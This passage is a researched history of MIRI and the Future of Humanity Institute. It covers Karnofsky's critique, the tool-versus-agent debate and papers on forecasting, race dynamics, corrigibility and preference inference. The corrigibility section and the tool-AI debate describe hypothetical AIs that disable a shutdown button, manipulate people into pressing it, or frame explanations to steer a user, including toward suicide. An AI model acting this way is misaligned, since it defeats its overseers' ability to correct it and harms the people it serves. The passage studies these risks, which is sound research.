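The institute ran a small summer internship programme in 2008, before LessWrong existed. In the summer of 2009, 15 forum members gathered in a big house in Santa Clara, in the San Francisco Bay Area, to work on the institute's projects. That December, Salamon announced in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009) that the institute would take visitors all year round. She asked for people who were good at getting things done, took rationality seriously and cared about reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects). She also listed more than a dozen traits that would count in an applicant's favour, including mathematical brilliance, legal training, management experience and any difference from the typical forum member.

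Applicants sent one email explaining why they were interested and what they could do. Salamon urged people who doubted themselves to write anyway, because she knew of more than one brilliant candidate who had held back for fear of not being good enough. At least 19 people responded. The institute paid for food, lodging and, where necessary, flights, but most fellows received no wage. One reader said a month without pay would be hard for him, so the terms probably favoured students and people between jobs. By the following summer, stays lasted from a week to three months, according to *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010).

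Fellows worked on decision theory, the forum's wiki, popular articles and academic papers about AI risk. Some helped build The Uncertain Future, a website that turned a visitor's guesses about various technologies into a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. One Swedish software developer spent five weeks of his 2009 holiday at the institute. He worked on that website, on another for the Singularity Summit (the institute's annual conference), and on papers with Shulman and Nick Tarleton. He later returned to look for a programming job nearby so he could donate part of his pay and take part in more projects.

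Yudkowsky asked Kaj Sotala, a fellow in 2010, to sit with him while he tried to turn his blog posts into a book, because he had found that he wrote very slowly without readers' comments. On the first day, Yudkowsky broke his previous record for words written.

The programme cost about $15,000 a month, according to notes from February 2011 that Open Philanthropy (2011) later published. A full year at that rate would have cost $180,000, more than a third of the institute's total spending of around $500,000.

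The programme's purpose is less clear. In a 2012 comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one person recalled that the programme was meant to prepare people for useful roles, including replacing the existing managers. A former participant doubted this. Staff had given fellows points for winning votes on LessWrong or writing conference papers, but not for improving the organisation or for administrative work beyond cleaning the house and giving people lifts. When the same participant offered to help run the institute, they were told that someone so competent should start another business.

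If this account is right, posting on the forum led quite directly to jobs, because votes there counted towards a fellow's score. This also helps explain why the institute had plenty of capable writers but was short of people who could manage it.

### Salamon and Shulman on the staff

Salamon managed the fellows programme, having taught herself from beginners' guides to management. She was also the first person prospective recruits met. When an 18-year-old who had left school asked what he should learn, she recommended practice in weighing evidence, then mathematics, physics or programming, then skill with people and the ability to finish things reliably. She asked anyone serious about the subject to email her, because in her experience people chose better plans when they talked them over with someone. In early 2011 she earned $36,000 a year, while Yudkowsky earned $80,000, the institute's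 president, Michael Vassar, earned $60,000, and its chief operating officer earned about $50,000.

Shulman did research and wrote papers, some with visitors. When the institute listed its most important publications in 2011, it put his *Basic AI Drives and Catastrophic Risks* (2010) first.

Staff and forum members disagreed about how much effort to put into academic papers. In the discussion under *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, Yudkowsky wrote that making his mathematics publishable mattered less to him than finishing his book. Dai objected that Yudkowsky's description of timeless decision theory had given him an intuitive grasp of it but lacked the detail he would need to look for flaws. Someone who got stuck trying to reconstruct the theory could not tell whether the fault was his own or Yudkowsky's. Dai also thought that academic status mattered for raising money,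 since most potential donors could not judge the research themselves. He did not think journals were essential, and noted that his own digital currency proposal had collected about eighty citations after being posted on a mailing list and a home page.

### Muehlhauser's rise

In August 2011 the institute published its *Strategic Plan*. The forum's announcement, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011*, particularly credited Louie Helm and Muehlhauser. The following month the institute hired Helm as director of development and Muehlhauser, until then an intern, as a research fellow. In November the board made Muehlhauser executive director. He had no management experience and was reluctant to give up research.

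He took over a small organisation that depended heavily on Thiel, who had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it had raised over the previous year. The February 2011 notes list four full-time employees.

The plan shows that the institute lacked much ordinary administration. It planned to publish audited accounts and policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers, privacy and senior pay. It also planned to list its board members on its website, advertise its vacancies and give every employee a job description. It wanted a line of credit because it sometimes ran short of cash when wages or rent for event spaces fell due.

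In the plan, LessWrong was a major source of money, staff and ideas. The institute wanted forum members to solve problems together, as they had with decision theory. If its income rose by $500,000 a year, it would hire two more full-time researchers, run a summer course for students who excelled at mathematics or computing competitions, and perhaps hold workshops with Bostrom's institute at Oxford. It also hoped a new organisation would take over teaching rationality, which CFAR did in 2012.

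In May 2012 Muehlhauser said he had handled almost every problem in the job by reading what experts recommended, consulting people who had already solved it and doing what they told him. Donor databases and strategic plans were standard advice in beginners' books on running a nonprofit. When he called the institute's advisers, most of them said nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice before.

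Yudkowsky explained that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not managed to either. Donations had kept it going long enough to pay Muehlhauser to stay on, well before anyone knew he would become director. Another commenter, who had watched several Wikimedia charities develop, thought this was normal. In his experience, founders often took years to adopt methods that looked obvious afterwards. Some improvements had also begun before Muehlhauser arrived. The chief operating officer, who joined in December 2009, was largely responsible for consolidating the bank accounts.

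By July 2012, Muehlhauser (2012) had told donors that the institute had achieved most of the plan's near-term goals. This was his own assessment, made while asking for money, but outsiders could at least check it against the goals listed in the plan.

### The forum's argument in academic form

Muehlhauser also worked on the problem that Dai had raised. He and Salamon wrote *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a chapter for an academic collection, which restated the argument that regular readers of the forum already knew. They defended three claims:

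1. There is a substantial chance that people will build human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly more capable AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could bring enormous benefits.

For the first claim, they looked for outcomes that can come about in several ways, rather than trying to predict which technical approach would succeed. Eyes and markets, for example, each arose independently more than once. If better hardware, better algorithms and knowledge of the brain all help to produce human-level AI, slow progress in one need not prevent it.

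The second claim rests on differences between computers and brains. Unlike a brain, which has to fit inside a skull, a program can run on as much hardware as its owner can buy. It can be copied in moments, and either programmers or the program itself can change its code. An AI that matched people in skill would therefore have ways to improve that people lack.

For the third, the chapter drew on Omohundro's argument about self-protection and resources and on the difficulty of stating human values precisely. It briefly considered a safer design, an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions, but warned that this also had dangers.

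One forum reader told Muehlhauser that his papers argued points too obvious to count as research, but thought them worth publishing because journalists and conference organisers turn to people with publications. That seems a fair description of this chapter, which contained little that was new to the forum. But people outside the forum could now cite the argument and object to particular steps.

### Karnofsky's critique

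People had repeatedly asked Karnofsky to evaluate the institute for GiveWell. On GiveWell's blog in June 2010, he called the risks from AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed at them, but he did not think the institute was a strong choice for donors. In May 2012 he explained why at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), which he posted on LessWrong, where he expected to find everyone who would be interested.

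Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute had designed a very powerful AI with what it believed were good goals, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked its formal argument that the goals were safe. He still put the chance of disaster at more than 90% if someone switched the machine on. He quoted a comment by Dai, who knew from cryptography that experts often prove a system secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security. Cryptographers have had decades to correct such errors, but the builders of an all-powerful AI would get one attempt, with no experiments beforehand.

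He then proposed building what he called tools instead of agents, an alternative he thought the institute had neglected. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with the reasons for it. Google Maps, for example, compares and scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can build software that does only the calculation.

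Karnofsky thought that even a highly intelligent AI could work this way, since almost all existing software did. Such a machine would have no goal that it could advance by deceiving its user. People could ask it to help design a safe agent, which might make all the institute's earlier theory unnecessary. He argued that the institute was encouraging a more dangerous approach than the usual one by assuming that advanced AI must be an agent. His example was Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter, whose warning about question-answering machines cited a paper that treated them as agents locked in a box.

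He had tried out the idea a year earlier in a dialogue with Tallinn, which GiveWell (2011) published, and by 2012 he had answers to the usual objections:

- Some people expected AI to become an agent by improving itself. He replied that programmers could let a tool improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop.
- Others thought that a tool would have to act in order to gather data. He replied that it could recommend what data to collect and leave the collecting to people.
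- Others expected someone to build an agent anyway in order to gain power over rivals. He replied that a person that reckless would not slow down to apply the institute's theory either, so the remedy was security against such people.

His third main objection was that the institute's scenario depended on too many assumptions. Less general AI might transform the world first and make present theories useless. Some of the institute's work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant. Overall, he concluded that the institute's work would probably have no effect, and that any effect it did have would be harmful.

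### Doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky gave unusual weight to the staff's abilities because nobody had ever done what the institute was attempting, whereas a charity that distributes mosquito nets can point to its past results. He saw little outside evidence that the staff could do it. Judging by their talks, even the institute's best-known supporters, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, seemed to disagree with its main arguments.

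He was most sceptical of the idea that the staff and their supporters were exceptionally rational. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on the subject, enjoyed them and disagreed with little, but he argued that someone can write well about what makes a good basketball player without being able to play. He wanted evidence such as successful businesses, major prizes or clear innovations.

Muehlhauser (2012) answered in July with *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He pointed out that rationality only weakly predicts success in life, and joked that inheriting a billion dollars would be more reliable. He made concessions on most of the other points about the organisation.

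| Karnofsky's criticism | Muehlhauser's answer |
|---|---|
| The institute had not made its arguments clear | Conceded; he was writing clearer explanations, but they took time and money |
| It had few impressive endorsements | Conceded; it had not tried very hard to get any |
| It avoided outside tests of its ability, such as making commercial products | Partly conceded; tests were desirable, but most products would distract from its mission |
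| Its staff overrated their own rationality | Partly conceded; he thought they were more rational than most people but had often overestimated it, himself included |
| It spent little of its time on AI theory | Defended; it first had to find donors and possible researchers |
| It lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, equal to 22% of that year's budget | Conceded; two former employees had taken the money, courts had ordered them to repay it, and at least three staff members now checked the accounts |

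Karnofsky rejected the argument that a tiny chance of saving the world justifies a donation, and Muehlhauser replied that the institute was arguing that the chance was not tiny. They disagreed more about what the institute should be compared with. Karnofsky judged it against all the charities a donor might support and advised people who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund until something better appeared. Muehlhauser compared it with the very few organisations that worked on AI risk and thought reforming one of them would be easier than starting another.

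### The dispute over tool AI

Yudkowsky responded to the tool argument in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), with help from Muehlhauser and Shulman. He argued that Karnofsky's simple design left out most of the difficulty. The machine would have to understand what its user wanted, predict the consequences of actions, find good plans among an unmanageable number of possible ones, and explain the best one to a person. Doing this safely, he argued, would take nearly the same skills as building a safe agent, so tools would not make the institute's work redundant.

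He also doubted that a powerful planner would resemble Google Maps. Mathematicians needed about 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube take at least 20 moves to solve, and about 15 more to produce a program that could solve any position in 20. A machine that outperformed people at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own programs.

Yudkowsky worried most about the machine's explanations. Suppose the machine recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. The user asks why, and nobody can check the answer. The programmers might respond by requiring plans that people can understand, but then the machine has to choose what to tell people based on how they will react. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a forum commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports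 that death is certain and soon, correctly predicting that the patient will commit suicide on reading this, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

This example does not refute the tool as Karnofsky defined it. His machine summarises a calculation it has already made, and it is not instructed to choose the summary for its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger against a tool meant for hard problems. A plain summary of billions of considered options would be unreadable, so something must select what the user sees, and the rule for selecting it can go wrong. Their main disagreement is about whether people can follow the reasons for a plan they could not have devised themselves.

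Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the natural form of software. He pointed out that computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, and that trading programs buy and sell too fast for anyone to approve each order. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post made the same point from experience. He would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. Muehlhauser added that if six teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. That is a good reason to expect agents, but he did not address Karnofsky's point that the seventh team might ignore any safety theory it was offered.

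Later AI systems did not closely match either side's expectations. The developers of large language models did not write a utility function for the model to maximise, which the institute had expected builders of advanced AI to do. They also cannot read a list of scored options inside the model, which Karnofsky had hoped would be possible. The same model can answer questions or, when connected to other software, carry out tasks.

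On whether the danger required a long chain of assumptions, Muehlhauser offered a version of the case that did not depend on an intelligence explosion. It came from the outline of an unwritten paper by Christiano, Shulman, Nick Beckstead and himself:

1. Machines will eventually perform most tasks, because they are easier to copy and modify than people.
2. They will not necessarily do what people want, and there will be money to be made by letting them act independently.
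3. Research can make good outcomes more likely.
4. The research should begin now, because it may take a long time and the change may come quickly.

He expected a quick change because of what he called a computing overhang. If the hardware is ready long before anyone writes the right software, the world could go from one autonomous AI to ten billion as quickly as the software can be copied, even if no AI ever improves itself.

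### From public outreach to mathematics

It is hard to tell how much the critique changed. Muehlhauser pointed out that he had been working on many of the problems before it appeared, and the August 2011 plan already included better financial controls and a separate organisation for teaching rationality. Plans for the Singularity Summit did change after the critique. The institute had planned to expand the conference abroad, and in July 2012 it was still raising money for that year's event, but by December it had passed the conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser called this the biggest shift in its operations since the Summit began in 2006. After 12 years of mainly trying to build a movement, the institute now meant to concentrate on research, and in 2013 it became MIRI.

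The new work centred on workshops where mathematicians and programmers worked on problems in the theory of AI. Muehlhauser, Helm and a colleague named Malo organised them, and Muehlhauser looked for technical people who might want to attend. Yudkowsky told Karnofsky, in an October 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), that his own task was to describe open problems as quickly as he could, perhaps in first drafts on Facebook.

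A workshop in November 2012 led to a result that Christiano was still developing a year later. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. Christiano found that a system that assigns probabilities to its sentences can come very close, because it can describe those probabilities almost exactly. The result mattered to the institute because an AI that redesigns itself has to reason about whether its own reasoning is reliable. Another of these workshops led to the paper on programs that cooperate by proof.

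Mathematical papers partly met Karnofsky's demand for outside tests, since a mathematician with no interest in AI risk can still find an error in a proof. They did not resolve his doubt about relevance, because a correct proof may have no bearing on the machines that people eventually build.

Soares joined the institute as a researcher about a year before he became its head. On 6 May 2015, Muehlhauser announced in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* that Soares would succeed him with the board's unanimous support. He cited Soares's technical ability, work ethic and speed at learning new skills. Muehlhauser was returning to research, and started at GiveWell on 1 June. GiveWell's offshoot Open Philanthropy later gave money to MIRI after Karnofsky changed his mind.

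## Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman at Oxford, 2010 to 2026

Armstrong and Shulman published much of their research through Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong joined its staff in 2011. Shulman was still a research fellow at the Singularity Institute when he began writing papers with Bostrom. They usually studied one assumption at a time from the argument that forum readers knew, such as how soon AI would arrive or how competing builders would behave. Outsiders could check such a paper more easily than the whole case for worrying about AI, which Karnofsky had found unconvincing.

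### Checking old forecasts

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined how far to trust forecasts of human-level AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers at the Singularity Institute, had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year with a 50% chance if there was one, and the median answer if the source was a survey. He had to guess whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline. He classed 62 of the predictions as expert, because the forecasters worked in AI, software or a related field, and the other 33 as non-expert.

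The experts often disagreed by fifty years or more. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and the time spans they had forecast followed much the same pattern.

A forecast that AI is about 20 years away is convenient for the forecaster, because it makes their work sound relevant and they will probably have retired before anyone can prove them wrong. Armstrong and Sotala rejected another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it.

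They had expected experts to do badly, because psychologists have found that expert judgement works best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and people predicting when AI will be invented get no such feedback. They also distinguished problems that need hard work from those that need insight. A manager can estimate when a video game will be finished, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture. Many forecasters had calculated when computers would be fast enough for AI without showing that AI needed only speed.

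Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering among experts weak evidence of bias. One person had also interpreted all the dates. Two groups can make similar forecasts without being equally accurate, and nobody could check accuracy for the many dates still in the future. The study is a good reason to be less certain about any date, including a distant one, but it doesn't show that AI is far away. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) applied the same approach to five well-known predictions, including Omohundro's argument about the basic drives of advanced AI.

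### What evolution can tell us about AI

Some philosophers and engineers argued that because unguided evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined a flaw in this argument. Even if intelligence were so hard to evolve that it appeared on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, every intelligent being would still find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet. We therefore can't tell from our existence alone whether we were extraordinarily lucky.

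How much we can learn from it depends on how we should reason from our own existence, a question Armstrong had set aside in his anthropic decision theory. Shulman and Bostrom illustrated the two main answers with a coin toss. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if tails, and puts each in a numbered room. You find that your room is one of the first ten.

- Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of everyone who exists. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, you had a 1% chance. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails.
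- The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours possibilities with more people in them. Before you see the room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. The number cancels this advantage, so you end at even odds.

The self-indication assumption makes it almost certain that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would then be far more beings like us. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that even if all the biological evidence favoured the view that intelligence evolved through extraordinary luck by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted the assumption should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolving it was not that hard. Anyone who finds this absurd has to look at the evidence more closely, and Shulman and Bostrom found two kinds that the selection effect does not undermine.

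The first comes from other animals. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses, crows and elephants have all developed good memories and the use of tools. Intelligent observers are bound to find intelligence in their own line of descent, but not in others. So the evolution of clever animals from creatures with simple nervous systems was probably not very hard. But the evidence does not cover the first nervous systems, which evolved only once, or the step from a clever animal to a human.

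The second is timing. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion. If intelligence requires *n* very improbable steps, one after another, the chance of completing them all within a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. The more steps there are, the later successful planets tend to finish. Hanson had calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as Earth did. With 100 steps, the same formula gives less than one in a billion. It is therefore very unlikely that intelligence required hundreds of such steps. We can infer much less about how improbable each step was, since a single step with odds of a trillion to one would also fit Earth's timing.

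Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution on a computer. They put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10²⁵. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second, and fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means running it a billion times faster than nature. Multiplying these figures gives 10³⁷ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed about 10¹⁶, and computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, so closing the gap would have taken about 140 years. With other assumptions about neurons, their estimates ranged from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second.

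Engineers simulating evolution could leave out much of what it did, such as inventing immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or 25. Their paper therefore gives some reason to think that human-level AI is possible but helps very little in predicting when it will arrive. The developers of today's language models avoided simulating evolution altogether by training on text people had already written.

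### A race between AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition between groups trying to be the first to build a powerful AI would affect their precautions. MIRI announced the paper as work that Shulman had contributed to while he was a research fellow there, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016.

The model has four main ingredients.

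- **Capability** is a team's skill at building AI. Each team gets a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- **Safety** is the level of precaution a team chooses, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- **Enmity**, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.
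- **Information** is what the teams know about capabilities when they choose their precautions. They may know nothing, only their own capability, or everyone's.

Abandoning every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, so how much this helps the team depends on µ. Skill usually decides the race when µ is 6, but precautions matter more when µ is 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

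Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1.5. Suppose first that neither knows any capability, even its own. Both choose the same safety level *s*, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/1.5. A win is worth *s* on average and a loss is worth nothing, so this raises the team's expected payoff by ε*s*/1.5. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The two effects are equal when *s* is 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%.

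If each team knows its own capability, then in equilibrium each sets its safety at half its capability, and the more capable team wins. The winner's capability is 1 on average, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk doubles to 50%. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks, which pressures the others to take risks too.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can take precautions only up to the size of its lead. If it took more, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. The average lead is 0.5, but a lead above 1 adds no safety because safety can't exceed 1, so the risk is 52% rather than 50%.

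The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for a few other cases:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

The teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Letting each team know the others' capabilities as well as its own can raise or lower the risk, and lowers it when enmity and µ are both fairly low, as in the third row. Adding teams generally raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is seldom weak.

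Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between competitors and encouraging them to merge. Secrecy about progress might also reduce the risk, although it would make trust harder to build.

"Racing to the Precipice" leaves out a good deal so that its equations can be solved. Every team has the same enmity towards every other, no team has partial or mistaken information, and the teams go straight to the equilibrium with no time to negotiate. No government imposes a minimum level of safety. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but some, such as testing whether a system follows instructions, also make a product more useful. Nobody has measured µ or *e* for real AI companies, so the model can show how competition might increase danger but not by how much.

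### An agent with no reason to resist

The winner of a race to build AI may discover too late that it gave its AI the wrong goal. If Omohundro was right, the AI will resist any attempt to switch it off or change its goal. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong looked for a design that would remove the incentive to resist. They called an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it.

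They focused on a simple case, an AI with a shutdown button. Suppose the AI expects 10 points for continuing its work and 1 point for shutting down after someone presses the button. It can then gain 9 points by disabling the button. If its designers raise the reward for shutting down to 20, it scores higher by pressing the button itself or alarming someone into pressing it.

Armstrong contributed a method called utility indifference, which he had proposed in a 2010 FHI report. The designers add a correction to the shutdown reward so that the AI expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button. If the AI gets 10 points when nobody presses it and 1 point when someone does, the correction is 9 points. When the chance of a press is *q*, the AI expects 10(1 − *q*) + (1 + 9)*q*, which is 10 whatever *q* is, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing a press.

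However, an AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses the shutdown button also doesn't care whether the button works. It would not spend even a little effort repairing it, and if it built other machines to help with its task, it would have no reason to make them obey the button. The correction also cancels the effect of a shutdown on the AI's calculations, so the AI plans as if nobody will ever press the button and doesn't prepare to stop safely. The four authors concluded that even this small version of the problem remained unsolved.

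The Future of Humanity Institute also published Armstrong's work on confined AIs that only answer questions. He considered them safer than general AIs but still not particularly safe.

### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences

An AI would need less correction if it could infer people's goals from their actions, which is the aim of inverse reinforcement learning. This ability would also help with a gap in Dai's decision theory, which needed somebody to supply a complete statement of preferences.

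Most such programs assume that people act in their own best interests apart from random mistakes, but people also make systematic mistakes, such as underestimating how long a task will take. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which they presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a program could learn without knowing how rational the person was. They described a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases.

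Suppose a man keeps losing to his daughter at chess. The natural explanation is that he wants to win and plays badly. Here are three other pairs of planner and reward that produce exactly the same moves:

1. He wants nothing, and his planner produces these moves whatever the reward function is.
2. He wants to make precisely these moves, and his planner perfectly chooses whatever he wants most at that moment.
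3. He hates making precisely these moves, and his planner always chooses whatever he hates most.

The AI can't rule out any of the three pairs by watching more games. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that it could already predict what the man would do in every situation, and all three pairs fit those predictions too. An AI that accepted the first pair would see no way to help him, and one that accepted the second would treat his losing forever as a good outcome.

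When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and a reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. Adding one short instruction to run the planner on the reward makes any such program produce the man's behaviour, so the program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The three strange pairs are hardly longer than this minimum, because each consists of a description of the behaviour and a line or two of code.

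The natural explanation seems to need much more detail, because it has to specify which of the man's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. We call that a bias, but not when someone pays more for chocolate that tastes better, and a program can't learn this distinction from people's behaviour alone. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and one person may change their mind about what was rational.

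A reversed version of the natural explanation also fits the man's moves. In this version he wants to lose, but his planner responds to any goal as the original planner would respond to the opposite goal, so the two changes cancel out. It is only two minus signs longer than the original, but an AI that believed it would help him lose.

The argument about the reversed pair is the stronger of the two because it requires only a programming language in which reversing something takes little code. Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that the natural explanation is longer than the strange ones. A critic can reply that an explanation may be very long and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, since nobody expects a short description of a human being. Even if the critic is right, the AI can't use simplicity to determine whether the man wants to win or lose.

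Armstrong and Mindermann did not conclude that the task was hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. An AI might need only a few of these. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea on simulated agents that moved around a grid towards rewards. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping off course.

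They assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar situations. This does not rule out the reversed pair, so they tried adding one of two further assumptions. One was that the agent was reasonably good at getting what it wanted. The other was that the program already had data on the agent performing some tasks with known rewards. With either assumption, they could try to train a neural network to model the agent's planner, then infer the agent's rewards from its behaviour.

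Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned so imprecisely that it lost much more accuracy than it gained. An exact model of rational planning did better, even though it was slightly wrong about the agent. Shah and colleagues thought that, for the foreseeable future, programs would need to combine data with what researchers already know about human biases. That fits Armstrong and Mindermann's result, since some of the necessary knowledge comes from people's judgement about one another. The experiments also show that finding a sufficient set of assumptions does not by itself produce a working method.

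### The moral claims of digital minds

Shulman also wondered whether AI systems might have interests of their own. In an early paper listed on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, he argued that competitive pressures would favour closely coordinated groups of simulated human brains. In *Sharing the world with digital minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2021) considered what people would owe to conscious minds that run on computers.

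Philosophers had long discussed the "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gets so much more happiness from resources than anyone else that maximising total happiness means giving it everything. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom thought the name insulting to beings that might really exist, and they described two kinds. A "super-beneficiary" turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency, while a "super-patient" has a higher moral status than a human, so its interests count for more than equally strong human interests.

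Digital minds might become super-beneficiaries in several ways. People could design them to enjoy life more intensely, or run them faster so that they experience more in each hour. Digital minds could also multiply much faster than people, because anyone with enough hardware can copy a program in moments.

*Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* quotes two principles that Shulman and Bostrom defended. Under the first, two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one has a brain made of cells and the other runs on a chip. Under the second, the same is true of two beings that differ only in how they came into existence. So if a digital mind has experiences like a human's, the fact that a company manufactured it is no reason to dismiss its interests.

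Combined with the aim of maximising total well-being, these principles could be disastrous for people. If a digital mind gets a thousand times as much well-being from a unit of electricity as a person does, giving any electricity to people lowers the total, and the highest total leaves people with nothing. But ignoring such minds could mean mistreating an enormous number of conscious beings.

Shulman and Bostrom suggested a compromise that humans and digital minds might both accept, whether or not it would be morally ideal. If digital minds made the economy a thousand times larger and humans kept 1% of it, humans would have ten times as much as before, and the digital minds would still get 99%. Humans would need enough power to enforce their share, and they might lose that power if digital minds became far more numerous and productive.

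*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* makes a fair criticism of the categories in Shulman and Bostrom's paper. A super-beneficiary is an individual who gets more out of resources than any human can, but Shulman and Bostrom also counted the rapid copying of digital minds as a reason to expect super-beneficiaries. If a billion digital minds each benefited from resources exactly as much as a person does, their combined interests could outweigh humanity's, but no single mind would have a special claim. The distinction matters in practice because a society could limit copying to keep the number of minds down, but that wouldn't address one mind with extraordinary needs.

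All of this assumes that a computer program can be conscious, which remains disputed. Shulman and Bostrom called for early planning about what kinds of mind to create, and for changes to moral norms and institutions designed for human beings. This practical advice is easier to accept, because people can make that choice only before the minds exist.

### After the institute closed

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, it had faced growing administrative difficulties with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff.

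Armstrong had already left. In February 2022 he announced on LessWrong that he was starting a company, Aligned AI, with Rebecca Gorman. Its early research concerned another case in which the same behaviour fits more than one goal. In the video game CoinRun, a program trained only on levels with a coin at the far right may learn to run to the right instead of to collect coins. The difference appears only when someone moves the coin. Aligned AI worked on getting programs to detect such ambiguities and choose the goal their designers intended.

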